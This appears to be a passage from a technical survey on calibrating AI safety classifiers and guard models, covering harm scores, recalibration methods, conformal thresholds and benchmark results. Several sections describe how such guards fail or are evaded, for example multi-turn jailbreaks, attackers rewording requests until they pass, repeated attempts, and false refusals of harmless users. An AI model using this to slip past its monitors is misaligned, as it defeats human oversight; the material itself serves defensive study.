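For a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the harm score is the probability of "unsafe" divided by the combined probability of both words. If the model gives "unsafe" 0.60, "safe" 0.15 and all other tokens 0.25, the harm score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. Some guards answer "yes" or "no" instead, and the same formula applies.

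The method needs only one pass through the model, but it requires access to token probabilities. Hu could not use it for GPT-5.4 mini because OpenAI's interface does not show that model's token probabilities.

Renormalising also hides how likely the model was to choose either answer. Probabilities of 0.04 for "unsafe" and 0.01 for "safe" also give a harm score of 0.80, although the model would almost certainly have written something else, such as a refusal to discuss the text.

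The score can depend on how the question is laid out. Hu asked general-purpose models to choose A to flag a text or B to leave it alone. Swapping the two letters cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 97% to 33%. The prompt can also affect a guard model's score when the model is asked to judge only the reply. Lek and colleagues tested this by pairing each of 250 safe replies once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard's average harm score for the same replies was 0.39 higher with the unsafe prompt. Scores barely changed for two guards that have separate instructions for prompts and replies.

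### Verbalised confidence

A language model can also output a confidence score with its answer, for example a number from 1 to 10. This uses only a few extra tokens and works through any chat interface, so it is often the easiest option when token probabilities are hidden.

The confidence numbers that models state tend to bunch together. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which concerns problem-solving rather than moderation, a model asked for a numerical confidence typically gave 98 or 99. When it had to choose from a list of verbal categories, it mostly used the top two.

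When a model gives many texts the same score, it is hard to set a strict threshold. Suppose a model gives its highest harm rating to 5% of safe texts. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of safe texts has no usable threshold, because even the strictest one flags 5%. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that verbalised scores caught no harmful texts on several datasets when false alarms were limited to 1% of safe texts.

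In Hu's tests, verbalised confidence was better calibrated than uncorrected token-probability confidence for all six general-purpose models, meaning that it was closer to the model's accuracy on average. However, it was worse at separating right labels from wrong ones. Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor separation, so token probabilities are usually the better starting point where they are available.

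### Agreement among repeated samples

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence estimate. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words at random according to their probabilities. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but five samples take about five times as much computation as one.

For a guard that answers immediately, sampling is a rough way to estimate the token probability. If the probability of "unsafe" is 0.97, all five samples will be "unsafe" 86% of the time, giving 100% agreement. With two labels, five samples can only produce agreement of 60%, 80% or 100%. Hu found that agreement among five samples ranked errors less well than token probabilities did for all six models.

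Sampling is more informative when a model reasons first, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports vote shares from 0.14 to 0.75 among five samples, not clustered near certainty as token probabilities are. However, the vote share at the first reasoning step was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be right.

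Repeated samples also cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that when a reasoning guard for text and images generated its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. If such a guard is wrong on much more than 2.5% of texts, its samples will fully agree on most of its errors.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

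An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose harm scores are averaged. Kivlichan and colleagues used ten copies of BERT, a language model that many text classifiers are built on. They also tried dropout sampling, which needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If it is left on afterwards, the model gives a slightly different score each time it processes the same text, and they averaged ten of these scores.

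The spread of the scores contains information that the average loses. Suppose ten models all give one text 0.5, while for another text five give 0.9 and five give 0.1. Both texts have an average score of 0.5, so the overall uncertainty, which Kivlichan and colleagues calculate as p(1 − p), is 0.25 for both. For the first text, all of that uncertainty is within the models' individual predictions. For the second, the uncertainty within individual predictions averages only 0.09, and the other 0.16 is variance between models, which suggests epistemic uncertainty.

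An ensemble of ten requires ten rounds of training and ten passes per text, which is a lot of computation for a guard model with billions of parameters. Dropout sampling avoids the extra training but still requires ten passes and control over the model's internals. Because the ten models in an ensemble are trained on the same data, they may all misclassify the same unfamiliar slang with high confidence. When Kivlichan and colleagues trained on Wikipedia discussions and tested on news comments, using ten times the computation lowered the Brier score only slightly, from 0.0246 for a single model to 0.0242 for the ensemble and 0.0241 for dropout.

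### A second model that predicts errors

When a guard outputs only a label, a second model can estimate whether the label is right. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained such models on texts paired with a guard's decision and whether that decision was correct. Bachar and colleagues' error predictor also uses the first model's confidence signals. The method requires labelled texts for training and a second model to run in addition to the guard.

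Faulkner and colleagues held out each of 13 datasets in turn and tested on it, to imitate a live service whose texts nobody may inspect. The second models could often rank decisions by reliability, but their lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.206 before correction. The researchers advise against reading these scores as estimates of accuracy on live traffic.

### Why reasoning makes the answer word nearly certain

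Some guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the probability of "unsafe" depends on the reasoning as well as on the text. If the reasoning ends with "this message asks how to injure someone", almost no other verdict fits. The high probability shows that "unsafe" follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning may be wrong.

In principle, the model's overall probability is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

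P(unsafe | text) = sum over possible reasonings r of P(r | text) × P(unsafe | text, r)

Suppose a classifier's reasoning leads it to give "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 in 70% of runs and 0.01 in the other 30%. The overall probability of "unsafe" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, but a single run will show either 0.99 or 0.01.

Chegini and colleagues observed the change by cutting off the reasoning after each token and reading the harm score at that point. For one safe message, the score climbed from 9% to 99%. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a more extreme test, in which a model that reads both images and text reasoned and answered, then did so again with its earlier work still in view. After a single round, the probability of the repeated answer was close to 1. Earlier text also pushes up the answer's probability within one piece of reasoning, even if the reasoning never states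 the answer word for word.

This is a problem for strict thresholds, because wrong flags get nearly the same scores as correct ones. Chegini and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B for safety classification. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved overall accuracy. Combining the scores from both modes recovered much of the benefit of each.

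*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. If a model settles on an answer at the start and its later reasoning only supports that answer, longer reasoning raises its stated confidence without making the answer more likely to be right. This assumption is plausible for Na's guard, whose verdicts hardly changed when its reasoning changed. It does not fit the message that went from 9% to 99%, because the model changed its answer while reasoning.

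Reasoning can also improve calibration on average. Hu tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version. Its accuracy was also 82% instead of 54%, so its high confidence was justified more often, though it can still be almost certain when it is wrong.

One way to estimate confidence is to examine the model's reasoning. *VERDI* (2026) is based on the observation that when a model's verdict is wrong, its reasoning often contradicts that verdict, even if the answer word has a probability near 1. The method checks whether the intermediate conclusions agree with the verdict and whether quoted evidence is real, then combines the results into a new confidence score.

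### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a fitted number T before applying the sigmoid:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

If T is above 1, scores move towards 0.5, and if it is below 1, they move away from it. With T = 2.5, the calculation looks like this:

| Harm score | Log-odds | Log-odds ÷ 2.5 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3.48 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
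| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | −3.48 | −1.39 | 0.20 |

For the first row, the odds are 0.97/0.03 = 32.3, with a logarithm of 3.48. Dividing the logarithm by 2.5 gives 1.39, which corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1, or 0.80. No score crosses 0.5, so no label changes.

The analyst chooses T by finding the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled texts the model did not train on. If every text in the sample scored 0.97 and 80% were harmful, the best T would be the log-odds of 0.97 divided by the log-odds of 0.80, which is 3.48/1.39, or 2.5. Fitting a single number takes relatively little data. Hu fitted each model's temperature on about 700 texts and got values from 2.7 to 9.0, which substantially reduced calibration error. With T at 9.0, a harm score of 0.97 becomes 0.60.

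Labels stay the same only if the cut-off is 0.5. Under the three-action policy in the previous section, a text with a harm score of 0.03 is allowed, but it goes to review once its score is corrected to 0.20. At T = 2.5, the same happens to every text with an original score between about 0.004 and 0.1. On a site where most texts are harmless, that could fill the review queue. If the correction is accurate, those texts should be reviewed. An operator who still wants to keep the old decisions must convert the thresholds with the same formula.

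Temperature scaling also can't correct a bias towards one label, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. In Yadav's audit, a score of 0.5 needed to be lowered to 0.24, which no value of T can do.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds a second fitted number, which shifts all the log-odds up or down:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. The analyst again chooses a and b to minimise log loss on labelled texts. With a = 0.32 and b = −1.15, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.24 and a score of 0.97 becomes 0.49, matching both of Yadav's figures. Both texts would now be labelled "safe" at a cut-off of 0.5.

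An S-shaped curve may still not fit. Isotonic regression allows any curve g that never falls as the harm score rises, and picks the one that minimises the squared error on labelled texts:

sum of (y − g(s))², where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a safe one

The procedure sorts the texts by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher share of harmful texts. Suppose six texts, from lowest score to highest, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means harmful. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so they merge, and the corrected scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

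The example also shows why isotonic regression needs many more labels than the other two methods. It gave the top two texts a probability of harm of 1 from only two labels. Where harm is rare, even a large random sample may contain few texts at the high scores where removal decisions are made.

### Corrections that need no labels

Operators often have no labelled texts from their own service. Contextual calibration instead runs the guard on an empty input, such as a single space or "N/A". It divides the probability of each label by the probability that the same label received for the empty input, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If s₀ is the harm score of the empty input:

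corrected odds = [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [s₀/(1 − s₀)]

The correction assumes that an empty input contains no evidence, so any departure from 50% must come from the model's own bias. Liu and colleagues found that the original Llama Guard gives a single space a harm score of 0.245. The correction would therefore raise a text's harm score from 0.40 to 0.67 and change its label to "unsafe". It requires only one extra run of the model, but the operator needs access to the model's instructions and token probabilities.

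The weak point of contextual calibration is its assumption that an empty input should score as equally likely to be safe or harmful. A blank message is harmless, so a guard that confidently labels it "safe" may be correct. WildGuard gives a single space a harm score of 0.005, and dividing by the corresponding odds would raise a harm score of 0.01 to 0.67. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration helped most guards on user prompts but made WildGuard's calibration worse.

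Batch calibration replaces the empty input with the average harm score m over a batch of unlabelled texts:

corrected odds = [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [m/(1 − m)]

Batch calibration has the same form as the base-rate correction in the previous section, with the new base rate set to 50%. It suits a batch that is half harmful, but ordinary traffic isn't half harmful. If 10% of a batch is harmful and the average score is correctly 0.10, it raises a text's score from 0.20 to 0.69. Liu and colleagues suspect that uneven shares of harmful and safe texts explain the method's poor results on several test sets.

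### What corrections can and cannot change

| Correction | Data needed | Can labels change at 0.5? | Can the order by harm score change? | Can the order by confidence change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Some labelled texts | No | No | No |
| Platt scaling | Some labelled texts | Yes | No, if a is positive | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | Many labelled texts | Yes | Only by creating ties | Yes |
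| Contextual calibration | An empty input | Yes | No, with fixed instructions | Yes |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled texts from the service | Yes | No, within a batch | Yes |

The last two columns differ because confidence measures the distance from 0.5, and a shift that brings scores on one side of 0.5 closer to it moves scores on the other side further away. Under the Platt correction above, a text at 0.97 falls to 0.49 and one at 0.60 falls to 0.27. The first text still has the higher harm score, but its confidence has dropped from 97% to 51%, while the second text's has risen from 60% to 73%. A queue that starts with the least confident items would now reverse their order.

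None of these corrections gives the model new knowledge about a text. Suppose a classifier doesn't recognise a coded threat and gives it 0.05, the same score as a friendly greeting. Temperature scaling at T = 2.5 raises both to 0.24. That may correctly describe how often texts with this score are harmful, but it can't show which of the two is the threat. Separating them takes something beyond the score, such as the earlier conversation or training examples that contain the code. (Multicalibration can do better than these corrections because it also uses the groups a text belongs to.)

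### Training a model to be better calibrated

Training can change both ranking and calibration, and may improve one while worsening the other. Focal loss is a variant of log loss for data where one label is rare. It multiplies each text's loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model gives the correct label and γ is a chosen positive number, so texts the model already classifies easily count less. Kivlichan and colleagues found that focal loss helped toxicity models rank toxic comments above safe ones, but made their uncertainty less useful for finding errors. On news comments, it also worsened a single model's Brier score from 0.0246 to 0.0377.

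Verbalised confidence can also be trained. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training general-purpose models to give a calibrated confidence score after reasoning. The training reduced confident errors without making the reasoning less accurate. The paper attributes this to a signal of likely error that was already present in the model's internal state, which the training taught the model to express.

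Other work changes how a guard produces its score. Na's ResponseGuard skips the reasoning and compares its internal summary of a conversation with two learned reference points for "safe" and four for "harmful". It combines the similarities smoothly instead of using only the closest match, which is meant to allow intermediate scores. Na did not test the closest-match version, so it is unclear whether combining the similarities improves calibration.

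Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard departs further from the usual design of training a guard to predict one verdict word, which they argue encourages it to react to a few suspicious words. When they revealed a prompt gradually, ordinary guards' harm scores often jumped from low to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details".

LLaDA-Guard is built on a language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text. To score a prompt, it hides 15% of the tokens and measures how well it can predict them if the prompt is labelled "unsafe", then does the same for "safe". The difference between the two log-probabilities serves as the log-odds of harm:

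z = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A difference of 1.39, for example, gives a harm score of 0.80. The formula assumes that harmful and safe texts are equally common, so scores on live traffic would still need a base-rate correction. The standard setting uses three random sets of hidden tokens for each label, so it takes six passes instead of one. During training, the model minimises log loss on the resulting harm score and also learns to reconstruct each text under its correct label.

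LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the 13 guards that Lek and colleagues tested, at 0.0875. They also tested the same trained model predicting the verdict word directly, but reported only classification and ranking results for that version, not calibration. It is therefore hard to tell how much of LLaDA-Guard's good calibration comes from its scoring method, since the underlying language model or the 40,000 training examples could also have contributed.

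## Conformal prediction and thresholds with guaranteed error rates

The corrections in the previous section bring scores closer to true probabilities, but they don't guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

### Setting the threshold

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set, meaning labelled texts that the classifier did not train on. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, apply it to toxic comments. Suppose a site wants to flag at most a fraction α of benign comments. It scores n benign comments, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes as its threshold the score in this position:

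⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With n = 999 and α = 1%, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The site then flags every new comment that scores above the threshold.

This works because a new benign comment from the same traffic, ranked by score with the other 999, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The site flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Tied scores can only make the rate lower. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but the site needs at least 99 benign comments. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the highest score, and the site can't flag anything.

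### What the guarantee leaves out

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the site might have collected. With any one set of 999 comments, the long-run false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the miss rate. A classifier that gave random scores would meet the 1% target and miss 99% of harmful comments. When Angelopoulos and Bates set α at 10% for a toxicity model on Wikipedia discussions, the model missed 30% of toxic comments.

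The chance that a flag is correct also depends on the base rate of harmful comments, so a 10% false-alarm rate does not mean that a flag is 90% likely to be correct. On a site where 1% of comments are harmful, only about 7% of this model's flags would be correct at the same error rates.

Finally, the false alarms may fall mostly on one group. If a dialect makes up 10% of benign comments and the overall false alarm rate is 1%, every false alarm could be in that dialect, which would then have a 10% rate. The site can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each group. It must then identify which group a new comment belongs to, and a 1% target requires at least 99 benign comments from every group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that send emails or make payments, setting separate thresholds for different parts of an action. An untrusted document may reasonably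 influence the text of an email, for example, but should not determine the recipient.

### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction can also return a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. For each of n calibration texts, the analyst subtracts the classifier's probability for the true label from 1. The analyst then sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as q. For a new text, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

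If q is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the prediction set. A text with a harm score of 0.9 gets the set {unsafe}, while one with a harm score of 0.4 gets {safe, unsafe}. Because the second set contains both labels, that text is a natural candidate for escalation.

Some sets may be empty, and those texts should go to a reviewer too. With two labels whose probabilities sum to 1, a set can be empty when q is below 0.5, and this only means that the harm score is near 0.5. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, interprets an empty set as a sign that an item is too unusual to classify.

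If a site automates decisions on every text that gets a single label, the error rate on those texts can exceed α. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the errors fall on the other texts. If α is 10% and 40% of texts get both labels, up to one in six of the automated labels could be wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a stricter procedure that sets a confidence cut-off so that, with high probability, the error rate among the automated labels meets the target.

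Rare harm causes another problem. If 1% of texts are harmful, the sets can contain the true label 99% of the time while missing every harmful text. The remedy is to calibrate on safe and harmful texts separately. Suppose that 5% of safe texts score above 0.7 and 5% of harmful texts score below 0.2. The site allows texts below 0.2, removes those above 0.7 and sends the rest to review. On average, it then automatically removes about 5% of safe texts and automatically allows about 5% of harmful ones. This resembles the earlier three-action policy, but the cut-offs come from error rates instead of costs. They stay valid if the base rate changes, as long as the texts within each class stay the same. The size of the review queue has no such guarantee. (*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) applies conformal methods to a different quantity, the disagreement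 among raters.)

### Bounding a chosen loss

Conformal risk control extends the method from error rates to other losses. Suppose a missed threat has a loss of 1, a missed insult has a loss of 0.04, and a harmful text that the filter catches has a loss of 0. The operator lowers the threshold until the average loss on n harmful calibration texts is no more than:

α − (B − α)/n

Here B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit on the expected loss for a new harmful text. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the average loss on the calibration texts has to be at most 0.0991, which is slightly below α to allow for the limited sample.

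The method works only if the loss never rises as the filter becomes stricter. A loss that counts only misses meets this condition, but one that also counts false alarms does not, because lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. A related method, Learn then Test, can handle losses that count both by running a statistical test on each candidate setting and keeping the ones that pass.

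Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, use this approach for guards that output only "block" or "allow". These guards have no score to threshold, so they vary the guard's written instructions instead. Their simpler procedure, CPS, generates 20 sets of instructions and calculates an upper confidence limit on the miss rate of each. It discards the sets whose limit is above the target, then picks the one that blocks the fewest benign texts. This gives a bound on the miss rate that holds with 90% probability for the chosen instructions, rather than only on average.

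Testing 20 candidates at once makes each one harder to certify. Certifying a miss rate below 10% would require a set of instructions to catch at least 51 attacks without missing any. CPS could not certify any candidate in 4 of 12 tests on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions to hijack a chatbot. A second procedure, CRISP, rewrites the instructions using restricted feedback from the certification data, and succeeded in all 12. Every certified guard stayed within its limit on fresh test data, but stricter limits led guards to block more benign texts. On one dataset, a CRISP guard built on GPT-4o mini let through 58% of benign texts when the limit on misses was 10%, and 86% when it was 30%.

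### Conf-Guard

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a chatbot produce something it should refuse. An attacker can spread one over several messages that each look harmless, so checking messages one at a time may not be enough. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies conformal methods to the whole conversation. The system updates a score at every turn, with lower scores meaning more danger, and ends the conversation if the score falls to a threshold. In the main version, it checks each reply before the user sees it.

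To set the threshold, a developer collects malicious conversations and marks the first jailbroken reply in each. Conf-Guard uses the most lenient threshold that would have ended enough of these conversations before the user saw that reply. For a new malicious conversation, the probability of ending it in time is then at least γ, a level the developer chooses. With γ at 90%, at most 10% of attacks succeed on average.

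This guarantee limits misses, whereas the threshold for toxic comments limited false alarms. It doesn't limit how many harmless conversations the system ends, so a guard that refused every conversation would satisfy it. That can happen if the calibration set is too small for the target. With 15 malicious conversations, any γ above 15/16, or about 94%, makes the system refuse every conversation.

How often Conf-Guard refuses harmless users depends on the score it uses. Zhang and colleagues combined the jailbreak probability given by existing guard models with a measure of how far a message lies from its five nearest neighbours in a collection of benign messages. This generally led to fewer false refusals than using the guard model alone.

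Tests of 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting found no violations of the guarantee. An automated attacker with 13 strategies produced most of the malicious conversations, and the rest were based on attacks written by people. Calibrating on 60 conversations gave nearly the same results as using all 416.

The attacks written by people were much harder to stop. Zhang and colleagues limited false refusals to 5% of benign conversations and used chatbots instructed to comply readily. The best version of Conf-Guard let through 3.4% of attacks on one automated dataset, but 47.2% on the dataset with human attacks, where the best existing classifier let through 56.2%. With false refusals at about 12%, Conf-Guard still let through 24% of the attacks on that dataset. A developer could have a 90% guarantee against such attacks only by refusing many more harmless users.

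Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that new jailbreak techniques may differ from those in the calibration set. When they calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. They tested the method only on jailbreaks, but note that it could apply to other reasons for ending a conversation.

### Scores that state a false-alarm rate

A service can report false-alarm rates instead of probabilities. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a system at Cisco that converts raw scores to a fixed scale. A threshold of 0.3 on this scale flags 1% of benign texts, 0.5 flags 0.1% and 0.7 flags 0.01%. A score of 0.5 therefore means that only about one benign text in a thousand scores as high, not that the text has a 50% chance of being harmful.

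Cisco argues that the probability of an attack depends on what attackers are doing, which changes quickly, while benign traffic is steadier and easier to collect. The scale also keeps its meaning when a new model replaces the old one, so a customer who chose to block one benign request in 1,000 should not find one in 200 blocked after an update. But these scores can't be used in formulas that compare the expected losses from allowing and removing a text, because those formulas require the probability of harm.

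Low false-alarm rates take a lot of data to estimate. If the true rate is p, the rate observed in n benign texts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, and for small p this is approximately 2√(p/n). To keep the margin within a fraction r of the rate itself:

2√(p/n) = r × p, so n = 4/(r²p)

Estimating a false alarm rate p to within ±50% of its value (r = 0.5) requires n = 16/p benign texts. For a rate of 0.1%, that is about 16,000 texts, which would give an interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.15%. A sample of 16/p contains about 16 false alarms whatever the target rate, and this count determines the precision.

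| Target false-alarm rate | Benign texts for ±50% | Benign texts for ±25% | Benign texts for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

Conformal prediction can guarantee a false positive rate of 0.1% with far less data, only 999 benign texts, but the guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. The threshold would be the highest of the 999 scores, and the actual rate for a given set could easily be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.37%.

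A classifier with few distinct scores can't match a low target false-alarm rate exactly, however much data the operator has. Many records can share a score, and a threshold flags either all of them or none. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested language models that rate harmfulness in whole numbers from 0 to 100. With false alarms limited to 1%, the model Kimi K3 flagged 23 of 3,846 benign records, although the limit allowed 38.

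Berlin tested the conversion on credit-card fraud instead of text. With a target of 0.1%, the rate was 0.1005% on transactions not used for calibration. However, those transactions came from the same dataset as the calibration data, an advantage that a live service may not have.

### Exchangeability

Conformal guarantees assume that the calibration texts and the new text are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this. Conf-Guard requires whole conversations to be exchangeable, but not the messages within them, so an attacker changing tactics partway through a conversation does not by itself violate the assumption.

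The changes that invalidate the base-rate correction also break exchangeability. New topics can make more benign texts score highly, which pushes the false-alarm rate above its limit. When attackers reword requests until they pass the classifier, the harmful texts depend on the threshold, so no earlier sample can represent them. The guarantee on the miss rate then fails, but the guarantee on the false-alarm rate still holds because the benign texts haven't changed.

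Repeated attempts are a problem even if the miss rate for each text is correct. If a guard misses 10% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Jawad and colleagues tested guards against attackers who could try up to 100 variants. A guard with instructions from an ordinary optimiser failed on 80% of attacks, while a CRISP guard certified at 10% failed on no more than 7%. The CRISP guard's errors were evidently far from independent across attempts, but its certificate does not cover this test.

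In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much false-alarm rates can rise when benign texts differ from those used to set the threshold. They set thresholds for jailbreak detectors, most of which read a chatbot's internal activity, to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from a curated dataset. On prompts from real users, one detector's rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chatbot. On another collection of real conversations, 19 of 20 detector-chatbot pairs exceeded 5%. Chance variation from the small calibration set explains some of the excess, but it alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%.

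Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed more attacks. For one chatbot, the same detector caught 57.0% of attacks, down from 96.5%. Against one family of attacks, it caught 11.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A small change in the threshold can therefore greatly change the miss rate, even when the false-alarm rate is close to its target.

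### Repairs and their assumptions

The simplest fix is to recalibrate on recent traffic. This works if the next texts resemble the recent ones, and it requires new labels each time.

If the mix of topics has changed, an operator can weight the calibration texts to match. Suppose election comments made up 10% of the benign calibration set but are now 30% of benign traffic. Each election comment in the set gets a weight of 3, and every other comment gets a weight of 0.78. This assumes that the operator knows the new proportions and that the comments within each topic, and their correct labels, have stayed the same. Weighting can't help with slang that never appears in the calibration set.

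Angelopoulos and Bates describe handling gradual change by giving recent texts more weight. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on the difference between each older text's source and current traffic, which nobody can measure exactly. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. If each text gets 1% less weight than the next newer one, the whole history is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted texts, far too few to set a precise threshold for a 0.1% error rate.

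Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive, so they can follow changes that nobody predicted. Their guarantees typically cover the long-run average error rate rather than the rate in any particular week. They also need prompt feedback about errors, but moderation services, which often learn about false alarms from appeals, may never learn about harmful texts that they let through.

Another approach is to detect when a guarantee no longer applies. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses calibration data from several known sources to test whether incoming prompts still match any of them. This can reveal a new kind of attack, but the operator still needs examples of it to set a new threshold.

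A repaired method can also meet its target without being useful. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested language models on four-option questions under a shift caused by social conformity. Calibrating each group separately left three of four models below target. Another way of building prediction sets looked robust only because it returned all four options. A moderation system that did the same would return {safe, unsafe} for every text and send everything to reviewers.

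### Formal verification

Formal verification offers a guarantee about every point in a defined region instead of a share of future texts. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three guard classifiers and drew boxes around their internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts. They then checked whether the final layer would classify every point inside each box as harmful. Because this layer applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum, checking the worst corner of a box is enough. All three classifiers failed, and some of the original toxic texts had scores below 0.07. A looser version models the toxic texts as a probability distribution and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold, which was 90% for the classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. These guarantees don't require exchangeability, but they cover only the final layer and the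 kinds of harm in the chosen texts. They are also a poor guide to accuracy, since the GPT-2 classifier had the highest coverage but was the worst of the three at separating harmful texts from safe ones.

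## Benchmark tests of calibration in safety classifiers

Conformal thresholds still work when scores are badly calibrated, but cost-based cut-offs and displayed percentages require well-calibrated scores. Researchers usually check calibration on public benchmarks, which are collections of labelled texts.

### Guard models from 2023 and 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve datasets. All nine could classify a chatbot's replies, and six could also classify users' prompts. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 0.144. MD-Judge, from Shanghai AI Lab, had the lowest on replies, at 0.114. Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 0.10 poor, so even these two models were poorly calibrated on average.

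Most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%, but their accuracy was lower than their confidence. The Llama Guard models mostly erred by missing harm. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, Llama Guard 3 missed 50% of the toxic messages and flagged only 5% of the non-toxic ones.

Two of the seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts. ECE on such a dataset, like the ECE Hu computed for harmful texts alone, mostly reflects how many harmful prompts the guard misses or classifies with low confidence. The original Llama Guard missed 49.8% of the HarmBench prompts and had an ECE of 0.681, while Llama Guard 3 missed 2.1% and had an ECE of 0.088.

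The ranking also depends on these two datasets. Without them, WildGuard's average ECE on prompts rises to 0.181, and Nvidia's Aegis-Guard-Permissive ranks first with 0.155. The six guards then all fall between 0.155 and 0.207, a much narrower range than in the published averages.

### Jailbreaks, unfamiliar replies and blank messages

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on prompts rewritten by automated jailbreak attacks. The six guards that judge both prompts and replies had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.51 on these prompts and 0.20 on the replies to them. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the replies do. The original Llama Guard's ECE was between 0.66 and 0.77 for short, medium and long prompts, so length was not the cause.

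On the jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.349. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a score this high means that at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. If both figures describe the same prompts, at least 0.21 of the ECE must therefore come from underconfidence, where WildGuard was right more often than its scores implied.

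Calibration on replies depended on which chatbot wrote them. WildGuard's ECE was 0.092 on replies from Qwen and 0.373 on replies from Koala. Each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 replies, so chance explains some of the spread. In a separate test on GPT-4's replies, every guard had an ECE of zero because the attacks had failed. Clear refusals are easy to label, so a guard can look well calibrated just because the test is easy.

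Other tests used inputs with almost no content. The original Llama Guard gave the single word "unsafe" a harm score of 0.82 and a blank space a score of 0.245. Liu and colleagues then paired a blank reply with 100 safe prompts and 100 unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply an average harm score of 0.37 after safe prompts and 0.84 after unsafe ones, although a blank reply is harmless either way. A guard that scores replies this way will tend to give inflated scores to polite refusals of harmful requests.

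In the paired-prompt test by Lek and colleagues described earlier, WildGuard's decision changed in about 30% of cases and LLaDA-Guard's in 6%.

### General-purpose models as moderators

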